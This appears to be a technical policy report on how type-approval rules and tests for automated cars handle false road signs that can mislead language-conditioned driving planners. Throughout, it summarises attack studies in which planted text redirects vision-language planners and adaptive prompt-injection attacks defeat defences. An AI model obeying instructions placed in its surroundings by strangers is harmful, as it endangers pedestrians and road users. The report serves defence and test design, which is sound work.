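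A false road-closure board has no legal force, so a car can ignore it without breaking the law, but ignoring a genuine one may be illegal. Because the two can look identical, a maker that wants to be sure of complying with traffic rules has an incentive to make its cars obey both.

### The duty to follow instructions

The guidance on the UN rules reinforces that incentive. The system must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road-safety agents, who include police officers. A UK proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, gives examples such as pulling over, giving way or avoiding a particular road. It says agents may give these instructions with lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or messages on a light bar.

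Regulators expect cars to deal with some written instructions, so a maker can't meet that expectation by removing all text from the camera image. Under the proposal, a car could also comply by having a remote operator step in or by letting the agent drive it. The car would then need to recognise that somebody is trying to instruct it, but it wouldn't have to decide alone whether that person is entitled to.

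GlobalAutoRegs' summary mentions no check on that entitlement. An assessor could be satisfied when a car complied with a genuine instruction, even if the car would obey anyone. The test would be far more informative if the assessor also showed the car the same words on a shopfront, with no agent present.

Makers cannot easily avoid the problem by excluding false signs from the operational design domain. A car can stop driving when it detects heavy rain, but to stop driving because a sign is false, it would first have to recognize that the sign is false. The UN guidance proposals also allow assessors to run confirmatory tests at the edge of the domain or outside it, so an exclusion alone would not prevent an assessor from testing with a false sign.

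In a paper for the October 2026 session, the UK listed requirements in the regulation that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Nothing in the paper's summary concerns signs, but a general duty to respond properly to signs will do little if assessors have no agreed way to check compliance.

### Which incidents makers would report

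The guidance is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027. An earlier draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), is meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations. It can clarify for a manufacturer that a written instruction falls under an existing duty, for example, but it can't create a compulsory test.

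The draft's list of cybersecurity events that makers have to report after a car goes on sale is disputed. It included "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the car's computers) and "ADS control channel manipulated". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace the first with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" and delete the second.

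Under the older wording, a false board would probably not count. The computer that runs the planner still works as its maker intended, so nobody has compromised it. "Control channel" naturally means the link that carries commands to the car, though a generous reader might say that a stranger's instruction manipulates one too.

The proposed wording is broader because it covers threats that exist before anyone has compromised a computer, but narrower because it covers only threats to a control unit and omits the phrase about manipulation. The proposal ties reporting to UN Regulation No. 155 wherever that regulation applies, so the uncertainty about whether a false board is a cyber threat would carry over to reporting. A maker that had listed false boards in its cybersecurity assessment would find it hard to leave them out of its reports, but one that had never listed them could say it had nothing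 to report.

Other categories could catch some incidents regardless of the cause. The Alliance says the draft's crash thresholds depended on whether someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. Makers also have to report performance problems that create an unreasonable risk, and SAE proposed judging these by frequency and severity. The authority would therefore learn of a board that caused a fatal crash, but it might not learn of one that turned away two hundred cars without damaging any, even though that would be the clearest warning that the planner follows instructions from strangers.

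### Cars that a driver supervises

A driver supervises most of the language-conditioned planners now on sale, so Regulation No. 185 won't cover them. They fall under UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, in countries that apply it. According to EUR-Lex, which publishes the EU's version, these systems "support – but do not replace" the driver, who must supervise both the system and the road around it.

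If XPENG still classes its second-generation VLA as supervised when it starts European deliveries, the authorities will have to rely on the driver-assistance rules. The new UN regulation will not apply to it, even if the regulation enters into force in January.

The driver acts as a safety layer, and a good one against some false signs. A driver who sees the car slowing for a joke stop sign can press the accelerator, and one who knows the road can refuse a false diversion. People are also better than current planners at noticing that a sign doesn't belong where it is.

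A driver is a much less reliable safeguard against a board that makes the car continue when it should stop. At 50 km/h, if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the mistake and brake, the car travels about 21 metres before the brakes act and roughly another 14 metres before it stops on a dry road. The car will hit a pedestrian who is 20 metres ahead when the mistake becomes apparent. The 1.5 seconds is illustrative and may be optimistic, because a driver who has repeatedly watched the system stop correctly will expect it to do so again.

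Regulation No. 171 deals with this danger mainly by requiring the system to monitor the driver's attention and warn an inattentive driver. The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't test how the planner responds to text. A system with an attentive driver could pass even if its planner follows instructions that strangers place in the environment. An assessor would need to record what the car was about to do before the driver intervened, because the driver's corrections would otherwise hide the planner's mistakes.

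### An approval test that already checks sign reading

European authorities already test whether cars can read one kind of sign, the speed limit sign. EU Regulation 2021/1958 sets rules for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit and either warns them when the car exceeds it or gently holds the car back. The EU has required the feature in all new cars since July 2024, although the driver can override it or switch it off for a journey.

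The approval tests include a drive on public roads, in which the system has to give the correct speed limit for the great majority of the distance. The regulation also lists the speed signs that different EU countries use. This approach is a useful model for a reading test because it measures performance over a whole drive instead of on chosen pictures, and accounts for differences in signs between countries.

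But it assumes that signs are genuine. The correct answer is the limit that applies on each stretch of road, and the tester has no reason to plant a false sign. The regulation's introduction says that an explicit speed sign on the road should take priority over other information in the car. This makes sense when the map is out of date, which is probably far more common than a false sign, but a car that followed the principle strictly would trust a false sign over a correct map.

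That assumption is tolerable for a dashboard warning but dangerous when an automated system sets its speed from the sign. An authority that reused the speed-assistance test for an automated car would learn how well the car reads signs, but not when it should refuse to act on them.

The tester could improve the test by repeating some of the runs on a closed track with a posted speed limit that conflicts with both the map and the type of road, and by scoring the car's speed instead of the number on its display. The runs would also need to include genuine temporary limits, so that a car could not pass by ignoring every sign missing from its map.

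### Between a safety analysis and a security analysis

Engineers divide a car's hazards among several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a software error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. Its subject is usually called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

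ISO 21448 is mainly about cases where a car does something dangerous even though its camera, computer and software all work as designed. A planner that obeys a false board is a clear example. Under the standard, the maker looks for "triggering conditions", which are features of a scene that expose a weakness in the system. The maker then estimates the risk, improves the design where necessary, and tests both how the system handles known dangerous situations and how well the maker finds unknown ones.

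The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A safety team could conclude from these exclusions that every malicious sign is the security team's responsibility. The security team, looking for someone who gains access to a component or a network, may find no intrusion and hand responsibility back to the safety team.

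The table shows how the division works for several reasons a car might respond wrongly to a road sign or closure.

| Event | Faults (ISO 26262) | Hazards without a fault (ISO 21448) | Cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken camera misses a closure board | Yes | No | No |
| The planner misreads a sign covered in snow | No | Yes | No |
| Workers forget to remove a closure board | No | Yes | No |
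| A hacker adds a false closure to the car's map | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger puts up a false closure board | No | Disputed, because the act is deliberate | Disputed, because nobody gains access |

A board left behind by accident and one placed deliberately by a stranger could be the same object in the same place. The planner receives the same image and makes the same decision, and the car needs the same distance to stop. Motive can determine criminal liability, but it makes little sense for the safety analysis to cover one board when the other might not be covered anywhere.

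One solution is for the safety team to analyse every misleading sign by its effect, whoever put it there. That would cover forgotten boards, adverts, jokes and crude attacks. It would not be enough for an attacker who prepares, because safety engineers usually weight a hazard by how often it occurs, while an attacker picks the worst case on purpose:

failure rate for accidental signs = sum of (share of encounters with each sign × failure rate for that sign)

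failure rate for an informed attacker = highest failure rate among the signs the attacker can find and use

Suppose a car meets 1,000 kinds of misleading sign equally often, and the planner always fails on two kinds and never on the rest. The accidental failure rate is 0.2%, but an attacker who has found either of those two kinds succeeds every time. The safety team's average correctly measures accidental failures, while the security team has to estimate how easily someone could find one of the two.

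ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, supplements the two safety standards with guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training data and the argument that an AI component is safe enough. A maker could use it to check whether the training data contained signs that a driver should ignore, and whether the recorded drivers obeyed nearly every sign in view. A publicly available specification is less settled than a full international standard, and following this one does not by itself prove that a car resists false text.

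Alagarswamy and colleagues earlier proposed auditing AI systems for errors in bad weather and under attack against the same worst-case limit. This joins the two analyses more directly, because both measure how wrong the system's output can be.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN session due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026 will discuss SOTIF, the comparison with a careful driver, and end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model goes from sensing to deciding. Japan has proposed that the group identify problems with such systems before considering amendments. It says in its paper that the systems' decisions are opaque and hard to reproduce. That would also make it harder to investigate whether a sign had influenced a car.

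The Netherlands wants to regulate AI through a management system that covers how the maker handles data, training, testing and changes. Its proposal aims to avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. Good processes would help a maker find weaknesses, but successive models can respond very differently to the same text. An authority that examined only the processes could therefore miss an update that made the car more likely to follow written instructions from strangers.

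### Europe's own rules for driverless vehicles

The EU has had approval rules for some fully automated vehicles since 2022, so a maker does not have to wait for Regulation No. 185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area or on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. Until 2026, makers could use it only for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

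The regulation requires the system to respond appropriately to traffic signs, roadworks and police, and to interact safely with road maintenance workers. It also requires the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its design domain. The definition of critical scenarios expressly includes exceptionally unlikely events, human factors and miscommunication, so a maker probably could not leave out false boards just because they are rare.

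Its definition of operational safety also comes closer than ISO 21448 to covering a false board, because it includes hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by "other road users", not only by people in the vehicle. A pedestrian who holds up a false sign is a road user, but someone who fixes a board to a post and leaves may no longer be one when a car arrives, so the definition may not cover that case.

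The regulation's cybersecurity clause is narrower than its driving provisions. It requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation No. 155. A false sign gives nobody access, so the driving provisions are a better basis for demanding evidence.

The regulation already allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, although the system continues to do the driving. A car stopped at a board that directs it across a solid line could use this arrangement, but the operator would still need a way to check whether the board was genuine.

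The required records would be only partly useful after an incident. The vehicle has to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop. For each event, it stores the time, place and software version, and the reason where appropriate. If a false stop sign triggered an emergency manoeuvre, the vehicle would therefore record the manoeuvre. It would not have to record a detour down a legal street, because ordinary turns are not on the list of events.

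In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* allowed unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking and added a list of tests for them. Testers cover sensors, cut the wireless connection and put objects with difficult surfaces in the car's way. None of the listed tests uses misleading signs or text. However, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios within the design domain. If a car park has written signs, the authority could add a test with a false one.

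Language complicates approval across Europe. The European Transport Safety Council commented on the draft 2022 rules in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, and found it unclear how authorities would check compliance with other countries' traffic rules. It is also unclear how they would check responses to signs in other languages, since the language of a sign strongly affected one model's response in tests by Ling's team.

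### The limited reach of the AI Act

On paper, the EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. A false sign made to mislead a planner is such an input, even if the attacker has not broken into any system.

But Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act places vehicle legislation in a separate group of product laws, to which most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. An authority can therefore use the Act as a persuasive model for a later regulation, but it can't refuse a car's approval today for breaching Article 15.

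The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly postpone duties for high-risk systems. For cars, it matters more when the Commission writes the separate vehicle rules.

### The United States, China and Britain

A safety case would fit poorly with US self-certification because the law requires federal standards to be objective. The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation but wanted any US version to remain compatible with self-certification. It argued that several provisions could not become federal standards as written, including the comparison with a careful driver, the ban on causing collisions and the duty to obey traffic rules.

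NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, with a deadline a year later. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, roadworks, emergency responders and testing methods among the topics. Any of these chapters could recommend tests with false signs, but manufacturers would not have to run them.

For now, the stronger American tool is the recall, which comes after sale. Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals show that a maker must address a safety defect even if no rule covers the particular kind of sign involved. The regulator still has to learn of the defect, which is harder when a false sign causes only a wrong turn.

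China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds further provisions. China also published a draft mandatory standard for supervised driver assistance for comment in September 2025. This standard may matter more for language-conditioned planners, because most of the cars that carry them are in China and have a driver. If either the regulation or the standard included tests with false written signs, Chinese manufacturers could also show the results to European authorities.

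Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same comparison as the UN rules. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The company would therefore be partly responsible if text on a sign caused its vehicle to drive incorrectly.

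The person who places the text could also be breaking the law. In England and Wales, an older law makes it an offence to put something on or over a road without lawful authority or reasonable cause if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A prosecutor could probably use it against someone who held a false "proceed" board over a crossing. A court might find the danger less obvious if a few harmless-looking words had misled only machines.

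## What a test campaign can and cannot prove

Under most of these rules, the maker has to show by testing that its car responds properly to signs. Suppose a maker puts misleading signs in front of its car 300 times and the car never makes a dangerous move. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

### What a clean result is worth

If the car fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, then for n trials

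chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, testers rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

highest failure rate not ruled out ≈ 3 ÷ n

A run of 300 trials with no failures puts the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 trials with no failures put it below 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

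Testers call this 95% confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means a system worse than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time, not that this car has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. That chance also depends on what engineers knew about the design beforehand. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves a related limit. A planner that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials, so the test often can't distinguish it from one that never fails.

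Multiplying the bound by a fleet's encounters shows how many failures it leaves possible:

failures not ruled out = highest failure rate not ruled out × encounters

Suppose 400,000 cars run the same planner and each meets one misleading sign a month. After 300 trials without a failure, the maker can't rule out 4,000 failures a month, and after 3,000 it can't rule out 400. The true number could be zero, but the maker would need 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit down to four a month.

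### Many frames, few scenes

A maker can cut one video into hundreds of frames and count each as a trial. But frames from the same scene show the same sign in nearly the same light, so they tend to give the same result. A standard correction from survey statistics is

effective sample = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per scene − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if frames in a scene are no more alike than frames from different scenes, and 1 if all frames in a scene give the same result. For 300 frames from ten scenes, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19, which raises the bound from 1% to roughly 15%. Taking 3,000 frames from the same ten scenes would increase the effective sample only to 20, so the maker needs more scenes.

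The 0.5 is an illustration, and a clean test can't reveal the true value because it contains no failures to compare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images taken ten metres apart are nearly independent. This may be reasonable for the surroundings, but the words on a sign stay the same as the vehicle approaches.

Correlation also matters when a maker tests the planner and the safety layer separately. If each fails in 1% of encounters and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01%. About 370 trials of each part without a failure would support that figure, compared with 30,000 of the whole system. But Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the errors of image classifiers, even when the classifiers differed in design and training data. At that correlation, both parts would fail in 0.6%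 of encounters, sixty times as often. The experiments used simple academic images, and a safety layer that relies on lidar should share fewer errors with a planner that reads camera images, but the maker would still have to test the two together to find out how many they share.

### Why a random sample does not limit an attacker

Even 3,000 independent trials measure only how often the planner fails on signs like those in the test. Suppose that the planner always obeys one sign in every 10,000. A formula in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance of meeting at least one bad case, which here becomes

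chance of meeting such a sign = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

where n is the number of different signs. A test with 300 random signs has a 3% chance of including one the planner always obeys, while a fleet that meets 50,000 has a 99% chance. An attacker needs to find only one such sign, so a clean random test is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

A fixed list of test signs can understate the risk. In CHAI, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 58% to 84% as the attacker put in more effort, so a list made with the least effort would have understated that rate by 26 percentage points.

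The gap can be larger for systems that do well on a fixed list. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that use software tools. Some of the strongest stopped most attacks on a fixed list, but up to 50% got through once the attacks adapted to the defence. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they already knew were vulnerable, so 50% is not a typical rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. On a selected set of its cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and a group of human testers together succeeded on every case.

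A stranger at the roadside has fewer chances to adapt than these testers, because they get only one attempt at each passing car. But an organised attacker could practise on a car of the same type, or on other models, as Ling's team did.

The 3 ÷ n rule does not apply to an adaptive test, because the testers choose each attempt based on earlier ones. A clean result shows only that these testers found nothing with the time and access they had. It is still more relevant to deliberate attacks than a clean result from a larger random test, provided the report states how much effort the testers put in and what they knew about the defence.

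Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk if testers score a sign on the same pictures they used to develop it. In Burbano and colleagues' drone-landing task, signs developed on a single picture succeeded 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% on new ones. Signs developed on several pictures succeeded 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones.

### From a wrong answer to a collision

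A wrong answer on one frame, a wrong plan and a collision are different events, and most research has measured only the first. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on AI in driving, found that 74.6% of the studies it covered tested a component without testing its effect on the whole system.

How often a wrong answer becomes a wrong plan depends on the model. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compared what driving models stated with the paths they planned in simulation. One model, MindDrive, stated a speed decision that contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames. The mismatch was 19.8% on the simpler question of whether the car would slow or stop. When the researchers forced a different decision, MindDrive's path followed it in 27% to 30% of frames, while their own model, trained for consistency, followed it in at least 99%. The same rate of wrong answers could therefore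 produce far more wrong plans in their model than in MindDrive.

Corrupted prompts had similarly uneven effects on Nvidia's Alpamayo 1. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in its reasoning and changes in its path. In their open-loop test, successful attacks on the reasoning as a whole slightly lowered the predicted collision rate, while successful attacks on the path raised it by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. A test that scores only the model's reasoning can therefore raise false alarms and miss dangerous paths.

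A wrong plan may not last long enough to matter, because the car soon makes another. Even in the model that Zhang and colleagues trained for consistency, the car's behavior differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, although the plan differed in only 1.8%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that test results for a component can differ greatly from results for the whole system. They tested altered stop signs that recognition software missed in up to 71% of cases. In a simulator with tracking, planning and control, the car never ran a stop sign, because it registered the sign before it needed to brake. The attacks worked best at distances where success hardly mattered. When the team redesigned them for the whole system, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The original result of zero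 violations came from only 30 runs per attack, which can't rule out a violation rate of nearly 10%.

Tests on recorded frames can also make a system look too safe. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on ordinary turns with no false signs. Four models planned 86% to 95% of the turns correctly on recorded frames but completed only 9% to 68% in closed-loop simulation, even under a more lenient rule. Turning the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. A sign that caused a similarly small error could also make a model fail a turn, although a single-frame test might record no failure.

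These results show that frame errors do not lead to collisions at a fixed rate. A tester has to record the model's answer, its plan and the car's movement in the same run, and compare them with a run without the false sign. Whether a dangerous movement ends in a collision also depends on who is in the way, so a run without a collision isn't necessarily safe.

### What each test environment can show

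| Environment | Legibility at a distance | Repeatability | Cost per trial | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Only at the recorded distances | Same images every time | Lowest | The car's decisions don't change what it sees |
| Simulation | Only if the simulator draws letters as the camera would record them | High | Low once the scene exists | Writing may look wrong |
| Test track | Real camera, print and light | Moderate, because light and weather change | High | Few scenes and runs |
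| Public road | Real, but for genuine signs only | Low | Highest for each relevant encounter | Testers can't safely put up false signs |

Simulators can have particular trouble reproducing text. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator in which an AI model generates the camera images. The model receives signs as plain grey boxes on a map, without their words. A tester could add a sign to the opening image, but objects missing from the map often cause visual errors. Nvidia trained a variant that handles inserted objects better, and reports that the simulator preserves traffic signs. But its main quality measures cover vehicles, lane lines and overall realism, not whether every letter stays correct. Image quality also declined over 20-second runs. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene start with real lettering, but can blur it when the car leaves the recorded route.

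Image resolution can also affect the test result. OmniDreams produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If a wide camera covers 120 degrees, a letter 20 centimetres high is about 12 pixels tall at 10 metres, roughly the size at which attack success levelled off in the Cisco team's tests. If the real car's camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide, the letter reaches that size at about 15 metres. The simulated car would then have less time to react to the sign than the real one, and could pass the test for that reason. The difference would disappear if the planner shrank both images to the same size before processing them.

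Testers can avoid the drawing problem by filming real signs. The 2023 stop-sign study filmed printed signs outdoors, measured how often software detected them at each distance, and fed those rates into the simulator. This works for a system with a separate sign detector, but it is harder with a planner that reads and decides in one model, because there is no separate detection result to replace.

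Results also differ between simulators. Gao and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 completed 66% of turns in one simulator, 42% in another and 28% in a third. The turns differed as well, so the simulators don't account for the whole gap, but a pass in one simulator is weak evidence of a pass in another. A maker can check how credible a simulator is by testing the same signs in it and on a track, then comparing the distance at which the car reacts and the path it takes.

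Regulators have not settled how close the match must be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a November 2026 workshop on virtual testing in UN vehicle rules discussed a proposal based on Regulation No. 185 but left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved.

Track tests avoid the drawing problem, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware. But track tests are slow. If each run takes five minutes, two eight-hour days allow 192 runs. Even if the runs were independent and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.6%. A track is therefore better for checking a simulator and testing the most worrying cases than for measuring rare failures.

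Tests on public roads expose cars to the real mix of signs and can measure how often they meet misleading ones by accident, but they are poorly suited to measuring rare harm. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles that driverless cars would need to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Almost none of those miles would include a false sign.

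### When the model changes

These bounds apply only to the version the maker tested. *Certified Control* argues that any change to the code invalidates statistical evidence from past miles. Zhao and colleagues are less strict about small changes, because a separate safety system may keep the overall failure rate steady. But they assume that thoroughly retraining the model or moving to another country changes the failure rate. Even an unchanged safety layer would then face different mistakes.

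Even a minor model update can change how often attacks succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the measured attack success rate fell from 5.8% to 2.7% between two general-purpose models, then rose to 8.2% with the next minor release.

A maker can't add 3,000 clean trials of an old planner to 300 of its replacement without a separate argument that the failure rate has stayed the same. Otherwise, the bound on the new version's failure rate is 1%, based on its 300 trials alone. Repeating the old tests can show which responses have changed, but the result is less informative if the maker also used the signs from those tests to train the new model.

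Frequent updates create another problem if the maker reports only its best result. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. If the maker tests twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. An authority that sees only the passing result can't tell how many versions the maker tried before getting it.

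## The evidence a type-approval authority should require

A passing test result is useful to an authority only if the manufacturer tested the right thing, so the authority has to specify beforehand what evidence it requires. No authority appears to have published such requirements for false signs. Existing approvals of AI-based driving show how much evidence an authority can demand, and the experiments on planners and signs suggest what to add.

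### What approval bodies and researchers already ask for

In April 2026 RDW, the Dutch approval authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a system that carries out several driving tasks at once while a person supervises. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, partly in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. The explanation does not mention misleading signs, and RDW withholds some details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

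Under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, a maker can seek approval for technology that conflicts with existing vehicle rules. It has to explain the conflict and prove with test results that its vehicle is at least as safe as those rules would make it. In *ADAS L2 developments*, slides from RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that end-to-end driving models may need this route because fixed numerical limits do not always suit them and their behaviour is hard to repeat in a traditional test. RDW therefore combines an audit of the maker's organisation with checks of its simulator, track tests, public-road validation and a "Driving Behaviour Exam". An authority could add false signs to that exam, but it would have to connect them to a requirement from which the maker wants an exemption.

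ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked whether RDW, the Dutch authority, had tested the system in other EU countries and at night, and asked it to publish the evidence behind its safety claims. The Finnish authority, Traficom (2026), is assessing how safe the system is in Finnish conditions, which include signs in Finnish and Swedish. A planner's response to signs in Dutch is weak evidence of how it will respond to signs in either language.

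According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal that led to a UN working group on AI in vehicles warned that authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development. The group has since drafted a reference document. A May 2026 version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists poor robustness, insufficient test coverage and limited failure detection among the risks. A false sign could fall under all three, but a manufacturer could address each of them without considering false signs.

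Researchers and consumer groups have called for stricter checks. *Embodied AI* (2025) proposes mandatory certification before robots and similar systems go into public use, "model cards" describing how makers trained them, and possibly a national test laboratory. Consumer Reports (2026) told the US regulator that safety cases need independent assessment, or they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, argued earlier that vehicle tests should account for threats specific to AI. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) offers a useful format that links each legal requirement to a test, a method and a piece of evidence.

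### A file with eight items

The table applies that format to false signs. In the last column, "required" means that the item is mandatory under a current rule, or would be under UN Regulation No. 185 if it enters into force. "Proposed" means that a named body has asked for the item. "Inferred" means that the item follows from the experiments but is neither required by a rule nor requested by a named body.

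| Maker's claim | Evidence | Checker | Ground for refusal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text can change only certain decisions | A list of those decisions and of what enforces each limit | Technical service | Tests reveal an effect that is not on the list | Inferred |
| The maker has assessed the risk from false text | A risk assessment that names environmental text | Approval authority | The assessment omits it, or its rating rests on an untested assumption | Required, on a broad reading of Regulation No. 155 |
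| Misleading words do not cause dangerous movements | Paired runs of each scene with different signs | Maker, with a sample repeated by the technical service | Failures exceed the limit justified in the safety case | Inferred |
| The results hold for new signs | Tests with signs the maker has not seen | Technical service | Results are clearly worse than the maker's own | Independent assessment proposed by Consumer Reports; unseen signs inferred |
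| The safety layer works when the planner fails | Dangerous commands sent directly to the layer | Technical service | The layer misses more commands than the maker claimed | Inferred |
| Investigators can find out what the car saw | Stored images of text, with the plan and software version | Technical service, using a staged event | The record does not show the sign or the plan | Data storage required; images of text inferred |
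| The maker will notice failures in service | Regular reports with incidents and distance driven | Approval authority | The maker has no way to identify incidents involving text | Reporting required; distance data proposed by Consumer Reports |
| An update has not made the car easier to mislead | New results for the new model | Maker and technical service | The maker relies on the old model's results | Notice of relevant changes required; sign tests inferred |

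The grounds for refusal are also mostly inferred, because Regulation No. 155 does not set these particular conditions.

### Saying what text may change

The other tests can check the car against the maker's list of decisions. A maker might say that a written board can make its car slow down, stop or take another legal route, but can never make it enter an occupied crossing or exceed the speed limit on its map.

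Some makers will say they cannot write such a list, because a single model turns camera images into a path and nobody can trace the effect of each word. In that case, the accurate entry is that text can influence every movement the safety layer doesn't block. This entry is still useful, because the technical service then knows that the layer is the only firm limit on that influence.

A more general objection is that rules should not single out a technology. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that regulators intend requirements for driver assistance to be technology-neutral. The file can be neutral too if it applies to any car that can move differently because of writing, whether the car uses a language model or an ordinary sign classifier connected to cruise control. A maker whose car uses neither could show with a few paired runs that writing has no effect, and leave most of the file empty.

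The risk assessment should also cover the training data. GlobalAutoRegs lists a September 2025 proposal by WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, for UN guidance on assessing datasets for automated driving. As part of such an assessment, an authority could ask how many training examples showed a sign that the driver was right to ignore.

### Four versions of one scene

A paired test changes the sign and keeps everything else in the scene the same. The technical service runs each scene with no sign, a neutral sign, a true sign and a misleading sign. The neutral sign has the same size and position as the misleading one and roughly as much text, but its words have nothing to do with driving. The CHAI experiments did not include a neutral sign.

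Two subtractions separate the effect of the words from that of an extra object:

effect of an extra object = failure rate with the neutral sign − failure rate with no sign

effect of misleading words = failure rate with the misleading sign − failure rate with the neutral sign

Suppose a technical service runs 200 scenes at occupied crossings. The car wrongly moves off in 6 scenes with the neutral sign and in 18 with the misleading one. The misleading words raised the failure rate from 3% to 9%.

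Pairing also shows whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the car fails with both signs in 4 scenes, only with the misleading sign in 14, and only with the neutral sign in 2. If the wording made no difference, each of the 16 failures with only one sign would be equally likely to occur with either. A split of at least 14 to 2 against the misleading sign would occur about 0.2% of the time. A test on 200 unrelated scenes for each sign would give weaker evidence, because differences between the scenes would add noise.

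The scene with the true sign is harder to design. No car can tell apart identical signs in identical surroundings, so the true and false scenes must differ in something the car can detect. A true closure might have cones, a parked works vehicle and an entry in the road authority's list, while traffic drives freely past the false sign. The technical service can still run scenes with no such difference, but it should report them separately and compare the car's responses with those of human drivers.

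The technical service needs to record the planner's answer, its path, the car's movement and the response time in every run. It can run most pairs in a simulator and repeat a sample on a track. On the track, it should alternate the signs so that the evening runs don't all use the same one.

### Signs the maker has not seen

A maker that knows the test signs can train its planner on them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), which tests planners in simulation on 34 types of traffic sign, shows how much targeted training can raise a score. One planner, PlanT-2, obeyed the sign and reached its destination in 5.9% of drives. After training on successful drives past the same types of sign, it did so in 72.3%.

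That improvement is real, and the researchers kept the test roads out of the training set. But the retrained planner also received each sign as a labelled object, and its training included every type of sign in the test, so its score does not show how it would treat an unfamiliar type. Scores for written signs could have the same limitation if a maker trained its planner on a published list.

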